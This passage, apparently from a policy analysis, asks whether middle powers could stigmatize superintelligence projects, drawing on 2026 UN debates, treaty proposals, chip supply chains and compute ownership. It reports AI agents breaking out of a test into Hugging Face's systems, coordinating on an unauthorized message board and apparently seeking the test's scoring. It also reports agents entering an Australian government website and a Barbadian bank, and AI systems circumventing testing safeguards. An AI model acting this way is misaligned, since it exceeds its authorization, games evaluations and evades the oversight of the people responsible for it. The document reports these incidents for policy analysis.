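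The Council had debated AI more generally a year earlier. David Lammy, Britain's deputy prime minister, predicted that "super-powerful AI" would flood people's lives and said the only way forward was "resilience", according to the United Nations. In 2026 his colleague Miliband said the companies' own leaders were right to warn governments not to leave it to them to prevent a disaster, and that "we cannot ignore them".

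Those leaders had just briefed the Council. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI, if managed poorly, could be "a risk to humanity as a whole", and Sam Altman of OpenAI said that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Both had already called for slower development, according to ABC News' *AI CEOs to brief UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026).

Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) lists what each speaker asked for. Amodei wanted common tests for loss of control and narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Altman wanted shared standards for measuring what AI can do and a fast system for reporting incidents. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, also asked for incident reporting and agreements to promote AI that is safe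 by design.

Unlike most nuclear-armed governments, the AI companies seem to meet Goffman's condition of sharing their accusers' standard. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe and under control. Campaigners can now judge OpenAI by that standard.

However, an executive who asks for regulation looks more like a responsible citizen than an offender. He can keep building while governments argue over the rules, and blame them for the delay. States that want to stigmatize the American and Chinese projects also have to target the two governments as well as the companies, and the American government did not share the executives' conclusion.

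### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Jonas Gahr Støre had started the talks that banned cluster munitions and had spoken in 2010 of outlawing nuclear weapons without consensus. On 21 September 2026, as Norway's prime minister, he and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). Given his record, one might have expected a proposed ban. Instead, he and the other signatories made three requests:

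- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments and regional organizations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI reaches certain levels of capability.

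None of this would stop anyone from building superintelligence. The signatories set no limit on how capable AI may become, and they asked UN members only to explore the idea of an institution. They also wanted to avoid "widening the gap between countries in access to the benefits of AI", so they were asking for a share of those benefits as well as for safeguards.

The call does not accuse the United States, China or any company of wrongdoing. It comes closest in a sentence about "capable AI systems circumventing testing safeguards" and getting into real-world systems without permission. Readers in New York would have known that some of these AI systems were OpenAI's, but the sentence attributes the conduct to the software and does not mention its owner. The nuclear ban's supporters made a similar choice when they condemned weapons instead of states.

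The Finnish presidency's announcement, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), mentions the heads of the largest American AI companies only to cite their warnings about where their own firms were heading. In it, Stubb said that countries could compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that cooperating was the right choice. Støre wanted the most advanced models to develop at a pace that let people keep control of them.

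Leaders of 20 states and the European Commission were the first signatories. Twelve of the 20 states depend on American nuclear protection, including Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. Most of these governments have avoided the TPNW, yet they publicly asked for international oversight that the United States opposes. Ireland, Kazakhstan and South Africa, which are parties to the TPNW, also signed. Austria, Brazil, Costa Rica and Mexico, which led much of the work on nuclear or autonomous weapons, were not among the first signatories.

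The number of supporting states grew to 21 within a day (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*) and to 32 by 20 November. The humanitarian initiative had 16 states behind its first joint statement in 2012 and nearly 160 three years later. But those 16 states declared from the start that no one should ever use nuclear weapons again, while the only thing Støre and Stubb's supporters have so far said no one should do is release models without testing them.

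In June, some of the same European leaders were asking the United States to share its latest AI models after it had tightened export controls, according to The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026). At the G7 summit that month, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said it was in both sides' interest that Europeans "can safely use the best AI models", and in September she signed the call. The two requests are consistent, since a government can want both access to a model and proof that it is safe, but buyers seldom try to stigmatize their suppliers.

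Campaigners wanted governments to go further. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the leaders' concern but demanded licensing, criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm, and a halt to the most dangerous work, including recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. He also wanted every country to shut companies out of its market if they could not meet basic safety requirements.

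This would be stigmatization in Link and Phelan's full sense, because a company that lost its markets would lose something it wants. Aguirre also blamed a specific target, Silicon Valley, saying that the companies' products were "escaping containment and committing crimes". But he did not mention Chinese developers, whereas the TPNW applies the same standard to every owner of nuclear weapons.

### From Paris to Bridgetown

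On 9 November, several governments and AI developers issued a joint declaration in Paris. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) describes their shared aim as AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". Two weeks later, Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. Developers probably would not have signed a text that condemned them. Macron also suggested that companies should have to accept the declaration's principles before selling in a country's market. That proposal is much closer to Aguirre's position than anything in the Finnish-Norwegian call.

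Barbados and the UN then held a one-day summit on AI safety in Bridgetown on 23 November. Xinhua reported more than 250 participants from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society. The United States planned to send a senior diplomat, and the UN expected Chinese experts to attend. The organizers left military AI off the agenda and did not plan a negotiated text, so no delegation could block the outcome and no government was bound by it.

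At the summit, Guterres asked UN members to start discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that cannot do this on their own. He wanted it within a year. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, had said three days earlier that countries could use the framework to build up their own safety systems, and that it would be neither a treaty nor regulation.

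The summit produced the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which mostly asked for a share of AI capacity for developing countries. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), the document urged governments, companies, banks and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the developing world. Participants also proposed shared regional pools of the chips that run AI, which reflects how few countries have their own. They also asked for support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control. Finland's communications minister, Lulu Ranne, saw the summit as heeding the Finnish-Norwegian call, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety stresses need for human-centric and well-governed* (2026).

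Neither Xinhua nor the UN reported any language in the Call to Action that blamed the United States, China or a company. Guterres came closer to assigning blame in a conversation with Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados. He warned that the capacity to turn AI into weapons lay with "two countries and a limited number of companies", clearly meaning the United States and China, and called this "an extremely dangerous development". But he was talking about weapons, not superintelligence, and he would leave office five weeks later.

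Mottley was more specific about what a small state might do. When an interviewer asked about a company whose AI agent broke into a Barbadian bank, she agreed that the company should pay and that her government needed a "kill switch" to stop using a company's models in an emergency. "It has to be a condition of the sale," she said. Barbados cannot punish OpenAI or Alibaba by itself, but many small states that set the same condition might get it into contracts. This would protect buyers without stigmatizing the product.

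Many of the countries that would have to join a condemnation are new to the subject. Guterres said 111 of the countries at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in July, had never taken part in a discussion of AI. Gill noted that rich countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. A government in that position has good reason to ask for help with AI before condemning superintelligence projects.

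### How Washington and Beijing replied

Trump gave the American answer to the Assembly on 22 September. He said his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" for controlling AI, and added, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." He also promised to watch the technology closely and lead in it safely and responsibly.

His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council the next day that worries about control were no reason to pause development. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He then said Washington wanted its allies and partners to "share in the benefits of this technology".

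In Sauer and Reveraert's terms, this combines rejection with pride. Their typology doesn't cover the offer of benefits, which gives governments that want access to AI a reason not to criticize the country that supplies it. The NPT offered non-nuclear states a similar bargain over peaceful nuclear technology. But nothing binds the United States to deliver the benefits it offers here, and its export controls had worried its allies three months earlier.

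China, by contrast, called for shared global governance and presented the UN as the place for it, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reports that China already regulates algorithms and training data and requires labels on AI-generated content. None of those rules limits how capable a Chinese model may become, and Chinese companies have kept building models.

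China took much the same approach to autonomous weapons, supporting a ban that would have barely constrained it. This approach helps its standing with the many governments that want the UN involved. It also makes an even-handed campaign harder, because critics can attack the United States for openly refusing, while China can say it agrees with them. If states condemned only the American position, they would give American officials their best reply, that restraint would hand the lead to China.

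The United States and China did find one area of agreement, AI incidents. Shortly before President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington that week, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries had discussed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that might affect national security. By 8 October the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between them on AI incidents.

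Bengio, Altman, Amodei and the signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call had all asked for some kind of incident reporting. Washington and Beijing took up this request, one of the least demanding made in New York, and dealt with it between themselves. Other states could still use the deal. In 2010 the nuclear powers accepted a phrase about catastrophic humanitarian consequences, and supporters of a ban cited it for years. By agreeing to warn each other about dangerous AI incidents, Washington and Beijing have similarly admitted that such incidents can happen. But they can also present the deal as proof that they are managing the danger responsibly.

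On 29 September Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Hiring outside auditors partly meets the request for independent evaluation that Støre, Stubb and the others made eight days before the signing, but they wanted the testing to be mandatory.

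The timing does not show that foreign pressure produced the accord. The administration had plenty of domestic reasons to act, including security failures at American companies and warnings from those companies' leaders. A draft from before 21 September, or an official's account of why the accord was written, would help settle the question.

### "Super Intelligence" as a badge of pride

On the day of the accord, Trump also signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" when they mean AI. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says the order did not change the legal definition of AI. Trump had already used the term at the UN, in contrast to Guterres's warning about "killer robots" (Associated Press, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, 2026).

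This looks like counter-stigmatization. A year earlier, the signatories of the Future of Life Institute's statement had used "superintelligence" to name something governments should prohibit. The president of the country most likely to build it then used the word as a boast. Stigmatized groups have often adopted insults in this way, and Cuba's leaders similarly treated American hostility as an honour.

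Trump may simply have wanted a grander name for the technology. At an AI conference in Washington in July 2025, three months before the statement, he said that he disliked the word "artificial" and wanted a different name. Turning a stigma into a source of pride also requires the target to know that others consider the attribute shameful, and nothing he said at the UN shows that he had the campaigners' use of the word in mind.

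Whatever his motive, the change could weaken a campaign, because stigma depends on a label that sets its target apart. "Superintelligence" used to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability. If the word also covers a program that drafts emails, a proposal to ban superintelligence sounds like a proposal to ban that program. American officials could then defend everything else called superintelligence instead of the dangerous project.

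So far other governments have not adopted the term. Støre, Stubb and their co-signatories wrote of "frontier AI models", and American law keeps its old definition. Campaigners could also avoid the problem by describing what they oppose, such as AI that its makers cannot shut down.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Campaigners against superintelligence long had no disaster to point to, but they gained a partial example in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to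 learn how the test was scored.

The incident had an immediate effect on diplomacy. The UN's scientific panel described it in a brief published as leaders gathered in New York, and warned that current safeguards were "unravelling". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, then told the Security Council about it. The same day, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June.

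Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible harm that moves a neglected danger up the agenda, and the Hugging Face incident fits it well. Investigators could establish who had made the attackers, which they often cannot do after a drone strike. The Australian case showed that a company's mistake can affect a country that has no say in how the company works. The humanitarian conferences similarly concluded that the effects of a nuclear explosion would not stop at borders.

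It is a much weaker source of stigma than Hiroshima, because nobody died and the main victim was a technology company. The deaths mentioned in New York that week involved another kind of AI. According to an American professor quoted by Borenstein and Peltz, a Russian drone had apparently chosen its own target in August and killed three Ukrainians. Campaigners against superintelligence cannot easily use those deaths to support their case, since a drone does not need anything like superintelligence to kill people.

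Delangue was also a different kind of witness from Setsuko Thurlow, the Hiroshima survivor who spoke when states adopted the TPNW. "We were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI," he said. He did not ask the Council to ban anything, but wanted companies to disclose full records of what their agents do. He also wanted more open-source AI, so that a few firms and countries would not control the technology. He warned against stories that use fear and science fiction to shape public opinion.

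Hugging Face used a Chinese model for that defence because comparable American ones had too many restrictions. Someone who hears this story could conclude that frontier AI is dangerous and nobody should build it, or just as reasonably that every country needs its own powerful AI for protection and that American safety rules got in the way. Accounts of nuclear accidents are less open to the second interpretation, since a country cannot use a warhead to respond to an accident.

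OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". Two months later its chief executive briefed the Security Council as an expert, which suggests that governments did not regard the company as an outcast. The Finnish-Norwegian call, which Albanese signed two days before he told reporters about the Australian breach, mentions no company. The most direct official accusation has come from inside the United States. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI has its headquarters in California, and the state's courts can order it to pay or to change its practices. Foreign governments that want to condemn the company could cite evidence from the case.

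## Strategic arguments: would the method transfer to superintelligence?

Governments have not tried to outlaw superintelligence projects, but the conditions that decide whether weaker states can stigmatize a stronger one allow a rough forecast of what would happen if they did. Some of these conditions are more favourable to a campaign against superintelligence than they were to the nuclear campaign, and others are much less favourable.

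### Builders who fear their own product

The AI company heads who briefed the Security Council seem to share their critics' standard. Their earlier warnings were starker. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent. Sam Altman of OpenAI once called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

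They have kept building despite their fears. Elon Musk of xAI has indicated that he takes part because others would build superintelligence without him. According to Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both favoured a slower pace at the 2026 World Economic Forum but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. This is evasion in Sauer and Reveraert's sense, since each admits the danger and blames the race. Campaigners can use this, because a builder who would stop if everyone else did has few grounds for opposing a ban that applies to everyone.

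A nuclear arsenal mainly endangers its owner's enemies, whereas a superintelligence that escaped control would endanger its builder as well. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory to examine when this shared danger would make it in a state's own interest to stop. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. Winning a safe race is worth 1, losing one is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe is a loss of C for everyone.

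Suppose, for simplicity, that a state would certainly finish first by racing and second by pausing. It gains from racing only if 0.85 − 0.15C is greater than 1 − W. If the winner takes everything (W = 1), the state no longer gains from racing once a catastrophe is about 5.7 times as bad as winning is good. If W is 0.7, that threshold falls to about 3.7. But a leader who puts the risk at 1 per cent instead of 15 would keep racing in the winner-takes-all case as long as C was below 99.

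The full model adds the gap between the two states and their uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. It has four outcomes:

- **Safe harmony:** both states pause because racing looks suicidal.
- **Trust:** each would pause if it believed the other would.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses, and the laggard races to overtake it.
- **Preemption:** both race, because each fears losing more than catastrophe.

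Outsiders could affect some of these quantities. Publicizing accidents may raise leaders' estimates of the risk, and a credible promise to shut the winner out of foreign markets would lower W. But a stigma that restrained American but not Chinese companies could produce subversion. Roussel and colleagues also find that confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, so each new advance in AI makes both the danger and the prize more believable. Anthony Aguirre, whose institute campaigns for a ban, co-wrote the paper. The 15 per cent estimate comes from surveys of researchers who disagree widely.

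A ban would also come before anyone had a superintelligence to dismantle. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) cites human cloning as a red line that governments have managed to draw. But AI companies and their investors have money at stake and would resist a ban long before the technology existed. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) forecasts that five American technology companies will invest more than $700 billion of capital in 2026, much of it in AI.

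### Naming what is forbidden

An inspector can count warheads, but superintelligence has no agreed definition, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt its development, define it as AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that ability, so their draft treaty limits the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), a computer's basic arithmetic steps. It forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

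This rule is easier to check than a definition based on intelligence, but it is a poor basis for stigma because few people will feel revulsion at a number. It would also have prohibited some models that were in ordinary use when MIRI proposed it, such as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The limit would have to keep falling, since the computation needed for a given level of ability drops about threefold a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would fit under the cap in about two years and one month.

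The Rome Declaration has a narrower target. It calls for preventing "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" unless there are means to monitor and halt it, according to Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*. Most people would find such conduct reckless, so it may be easier to condemn. But a company could reply that it had an off switch, and outsiders would find it hard to judge whether the switch would work. A treaty could condemn the conduct in its main text and leave the computing limits to an annex that experts revise.

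### Visible harm and wanted benefits

The strongest evidence for banning superintelligence would be a disaster that nobody may survive, so campaigners have to use smaller incidents. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model because of the model's hacking ability. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that the combination of a visible threat and public outcry gave middle powers a rare chance to coordinate. But a government that fears hacking may want better AI for its own defence, as Hugging Face did.

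Preserving the benefits is a harder problem. The NPT could promise reactors while forbidding bombs. Scher and colleagues attempt a similar division, keeping existing models and narrow uses such as self-driving cars but stopping the development of more capable general models. The next general model might also be the one that finds new medicines, so stopping it could block benefits along with dangers. Leicht, in *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, warns that countries that opt out of frontier AI could fall behind those that use it well, perhaps permanently.

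The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* accepts nuclear arms control as a model for red lines and crisis channels but not for enforcement, because nobody can inspect an AI model "the way you inspect a reactor". That is true of the model itself, though the hardware is easier to find. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites research describing computing power as detectable, quantifiable and dependent on very few suppliers. Inspectors could therefore watch the data centres, but they would still need to enter them, because chips training a new model can look from the outside like chips answering customers' questions.

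### Shaming companies and researchers

Nuclear weapons laboratories have one customer, but AI companies need investors, buyers and scarce staff. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier research. Many AI researchers are already uneasy. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, cited by Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a disaster such as human extinction. If universities and colleagues came to regard the work as shameful, a company could lose people it cannot quickly replace.

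But the most careful people would probably leave first, and the remaining staff might be less cautious. The US government can also replace a reluctant company, as it did when OpenAI took over Anthropic's military work. In China, researchers have signed warnings about AI, but no independent campaign can press the government to act on them.

Polls cited by Roussel and colleagues found that 64 per cent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe, almost exactly the share that supported the TPNW before hearing any official argument against it. Some of the clearest political support comes from other countries. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, counts more than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers who have called for binding limits. A former British defence secretary also argued for a ban in RUSI's *The Case for Banning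 Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*. These politicians can press their own governments to join a treaty, but they have no vote on US policy.

Both great powers also lead groups of friendly states that treat leadership in AI as an honour. Brookings reports that Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains, has 24 signatories, while China's World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization began with 29 members. The US State Department wrote in a draft letter that signing up to Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own", according to The Jerusalem Post. A treaty against American AI projects would probably count as such an initiative. Kazakhstan, a leading supporter of the TPNW, has joined both groups.

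### Less than a decade

Scher and colleagues cite median forecasts from 2028 to 2033 for when AI will automate its own development. A campaign that started in 2027 and took ten years, as ICAN's did, would produce a treaty in 2037, after all of those dates. Governments can negotiate a treaty faster, as they did in 14 months for landmines, but they cannot decide when people will find something shameful.

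Weaker states may also lose influence as they wait. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* predicts that middle powers will lose much of their diplomatic leverage if American and Chinese companies automate large parts of their countries' economies. A country that can produce almost everything at home has less reason to care what its trading partners think.

### An assistance clause for AI

A treaty modelled on the TPNW would ban its parties from helping, encouraging or inducing anyone to develop superintelligence, and from letting anyone train it on their territory. A few of them could withhold something valuable from the supply chain. The table combines supplier information from MIRI, Brookings and Modern Diplomacy's *Caught in the AI crossfire* (2026) with a rough judgement of what a refusal to supply would do.

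| What the projects need | Who could refuse it | Likely effect on the projects |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Taiwan, home of TSMC, which makes almost all of them | Severe |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Small at first, then severe |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea, home of SK Hynix and Samsung | Severe, though the American firm Micron also makes it |
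| Optics, wafers and chemicals | Germany, Japan and others | Large if they act together |
| Refined minerals | Mainly China | Large for American projects, little for Chinese ones |
| Land and power for data centres | Many states, including in Latin America | Small, since companies can build elsewhere |
| Data labelling | Many lower-income states | Small |
| Capital | States with large pension or sovereign wealth funds | Small to moderate |
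| Researchers | Any state that trains them | Slow and uncertain |

Taiwan could withhold the most, but it is among the states least likely to do so because it depends on the United States for its defence. It is also outside the UN. The states with the most freedom to act mainly supply things that a company can get elsewhere.

Deciding what counts as assistance would be harder than it was for nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML sells a machine to TSMC, which makes a chip for Nvidia, which sells it to a cloud company, which rents it to a developer. The same machine makes chips for phones and hospital scanners. Under the test that Norwegian People's Aid applies to the TPNW, the Dutch government would be assisting if it knew that ASML's sale would contribute significantly to a superintelligence project. Parties could deal with this by requiring buyers to promise that nobody will use the chips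 for forbidden training, much as sellers of uranium insist on peaceful use.

Subscriptions to AI services raise a different problem, because they help fund the companies' next models. If an AI ban treated buying these services as prohibited assistance, nearly every state would be in breach on the day it joined. Parties would have to give up services their economies use, unlike most parties to the TPNW, so fewer states would join. But the projects would lose a customer with each state that did.

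### If the Netherlands joined

Suppose the Dutch government joined such a ban. It would have to:

1. refuse permission for any data centre that trains models above the limit;
2. stop ASML from selling or servicing its most advanced machines unless the buyer's chips go only to permitted uses;
3. bar Dutch banks and pension funds from financing work on superintelligence;
4. forbid people and institutions under its jurisdiction to take part in that work abroad;
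5. withdraw any official statement that encourages either country's race.

Only the ASML measure would do much damage. The projects could keep using the chips they had, and factories could run their installed machines until they needed parts or repairs, but new factories would stall. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), such cut-offs hurt immediately because nobody can approve a new supplier quickly, but over time they encourage stockpiling, substitutes and rival supply chains. The Netherlands could probably slow the projects for some years, but it could do this effectively only once.

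The measure would also be uneven. China already cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines, so the new restriction would mainly affect chips for American companies. American officials would say that the Dutch were helping China win, and that objection would be reasonable unless the coalition also denied Chinese developers something comparable.

The United States could retaliate. Its export rules already cover some chip equipment made abroad with American technology. Brookings expects Washington might restrict advanced processors, tighten cloud contracts or use security relationships to discourage even a much milder coalition. The Netherlands would also risk losing access to American AI. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that states in the chip supply chain have real leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". The risk would be smaller if South Korea,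 Japan and Germany acted at the same time, because the United States could not punish all of them without damaging its own supply of chips.

### A coalition built on coercion

Two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have proposed an agreement under which middle powers would use this leverage together. The proposal follows from *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, which forecasts that once AI does most AI research, the leader will improve fastest and its lead can only grow. The race would then end in one country's permanent dominance, loss of control or a great-power war. A middle power's usual strategy is to ally with a superpower and hope it wins, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". Even if the superpower wins, the ally would have no recourse against it.

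The proposed agreement would take effect when its signatories had at least 20 per cent of world GDP and 20 per cent of world population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software and block AI services from non-members. If a state continued dangerous research outside an agreed system of verification, members would jointly escalate from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally full economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

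The TPNW has no penalties of this kind because its supporters expected stigma to work over decades, and deterrence, though dangerous, might prevent nuclear war in the meantime. Conjecture and ControlAI think an AI race can have a permanent winner. A government that expected to dominate the world within three years would care little about its reputation, so the coalition would have to make racing fail or impose penalties that outweighed the gains from winning.

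Several of the assumptions are doubtful. The entry threshold is harder to meet than it looks, because its GDP and population requirements call for different countries. The European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have well over a fifth of world GDP but less than a tenth of its people. To reach 20 per cent of the population, they would need India, which has more than a sixth, or a large group of countries such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. The coalition would have to unite American allies with the states that wrote the TPNW, which those allies opposed.

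The threshold also would not guarantee much control over AI itself. The United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing power used for frontier AI, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A coalition could meet both 20 per cent tests without Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and it would then have little to withhold except access to its markets.

Members would also have to stay united. Leicht praises the plan for acknowledging what forcing the superpowers would take, but he objects that it has no way to back out and greatly rewards any member that defects. Washington could offer one government a tariff exemption or early access to a model while threatening the next. The plan's supporters reply that members could penalize defectors heavily and that leaders who really feared extinction or permanent subordination would be hard to bribe. That would take deeper conviction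 than most governments have shown.

The claim of self-defence is weaker still. The UN Charter recognizes the right "if an armed attack occurs", and few lawyers would accept that training a model is an armed attack. Most members could not credibly threaten the United States or China anyway, and parties to the TPNW could not rely on British or French nuclear weapons to back the threat. A coalition that threatened war would also lose the moral advantage that stigma depends on.

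### Starting with Washington and Beijing

Under MIRI's draft, the United States and China, the states that would have to stop, would first form an executive council and agree to the computing limits, then bring in everyone else. Scher and colleagues reason that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months.

Their draft resembles the NPT more than the TPNW. It provides for inspections, offers members supervised use of AI and denies advanced chips to outsiders. But it goes further than the NPT's promise not to assist proliferation, requiring each party to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop development anywhere, because a single superintelligence could be fatal. MIRI's *Summary* says that parties could turn to narrow cyber and military operations if other methods failed. The draft is therefore coercive too, but the states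 with most of the power would use that coercion.

Finke focuses on how an agreement should end. He assumes that NATO members and China have accepted a computing limit but cannot switch off each other's chips, so the main reason to comply is the damage cheating would do to a state's reputation.

| | TPNW | Middle-power agreement | MIRI's draft | Finke's scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts | Non-nuclear states | States with 20% of world GDP and population | United States and China | NATO members and China |
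| What mainly restrains states | Stigma | Trade penalties, then force | Inspection, chip controls, then force | Reputation |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely | Not the proposal's focus | Until development is safe, perhaps decades | Five years, with a possible two-year extension |
| How a party leaves | 12 months' notice, suspended in war | Supporters suggest heavy penalties | 12 months, while disabling its large chip clusters | 4 months' notice |

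Finke chose a four-month notice period because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. A party that saw an outsider start building could leave in time to stay ahead. This makes joining less risky, but a government could also prepare while still bound by the limit and resume racing with little delay. The TPNW's longer notice period deters exit better but would probably make a nervous superpower refuse to join.

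Finke's argument relies on reputation, so the stigma theory could still apply after states sign. Even if shame doesn't get Washington and Beijing to sign, it might help keep them from cheating once they have publicly accepted the rule. Finke adds that reputation matters most while states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states without it, and he is uncertain whether they will.

### Do only the great powers matter?

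Leicht makes the strongest case for leaving development to the two great powers. He argues that American developers can ask Washington to fight burdensome foreign rules, and he expects this to limit the EU's AI Act. He sees no way for the UN to restrain a major power against its will. He also thinks foreign pressure does harm, because American opponents of safety rules can dismiss them as European imports. He therefore thinks middle powers should prepare for AI misuse and economic disruption at home.

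A plan reported in Axios' *First look* (2026) likewise depends on a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China. ControlAI's founder, Miotti, also wants the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek an international agreement, but his organization helped design a plan that does not wait for it.

Supporters of outside pressure answer that the great powers have shown little sign of starting by themselves. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues that responsibility has passed to a "reluctant coalition" of middle powers, even though they rely on American companies. *AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence* suggests that France, Britain and the EU could form an open coalition early and announce in advance what would provoke a response. The Australian Institute of International Affairs suggests a more modest role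 for middle powers, drafting rules that neither the US nor China would accept from the other.

Leicht's objections count most against coercion and less against drafting a rule and making the case for it. Those steps take few resources and could matter if an accident changed opinion in Washington or Beijing. Even MIRI's plan depends on Taiwan and the Netherlands for its chip controls. Outsiders would have the best chance of bringing the great powers to negotiate if they asked both to stop on the same terms, since neither government wants to stop alone.

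Leicht concedes that middle powers might regain influence over development if they first became a third centre of power in AI. This would take years and enormous sums of money, and it could add another competitor to the race they wanted to stop.

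## Market and access data: dependence on American and Chinese AI providers

Most parties to the TPNW had neither nuclear weapons nor an ally's nuclear protection, so they lost little by condemning the bomb. They could lose more by condemning superintelligence projects, because they would be attacking the main ambition of their own AI suppliers. People in almost every country use AI from American or Chinese companies, and many businesses and ministries now run their own services on it.

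### Who owns the computers

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing capacity added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, which leaves less than a fifth for the rest of the world. At the end of 2025, five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI put the share of all Chinese companies at just over 5 per cent, not counting chips smuggled past American export controls.

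Most countries other than the United States and China rent the computing power they use for AI. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, only 32 countries have data centres powerful enough for advanced AI development. American and Chinese companies run more than 90 per cent of the data centres that other organizations use for AI work.

A data centre on a country's own soil can still be under foreign control. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined 775 data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operated only 18 per cent of the projects, but these made up 48 per cent of the total value. Among projects meant for AI, the American share of value was 56 per cent. International law lets a state regulate its own companies abroad, so the US government could order an American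 operator in Vienna or Nairobi to refuse a customer. The data stop in 2024, and the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value, so the true American share may be higher.

China is much stronger in models than in hardware. The table adds figures from CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* (2026) and the supply-chain study *Artificial Intelligence*.

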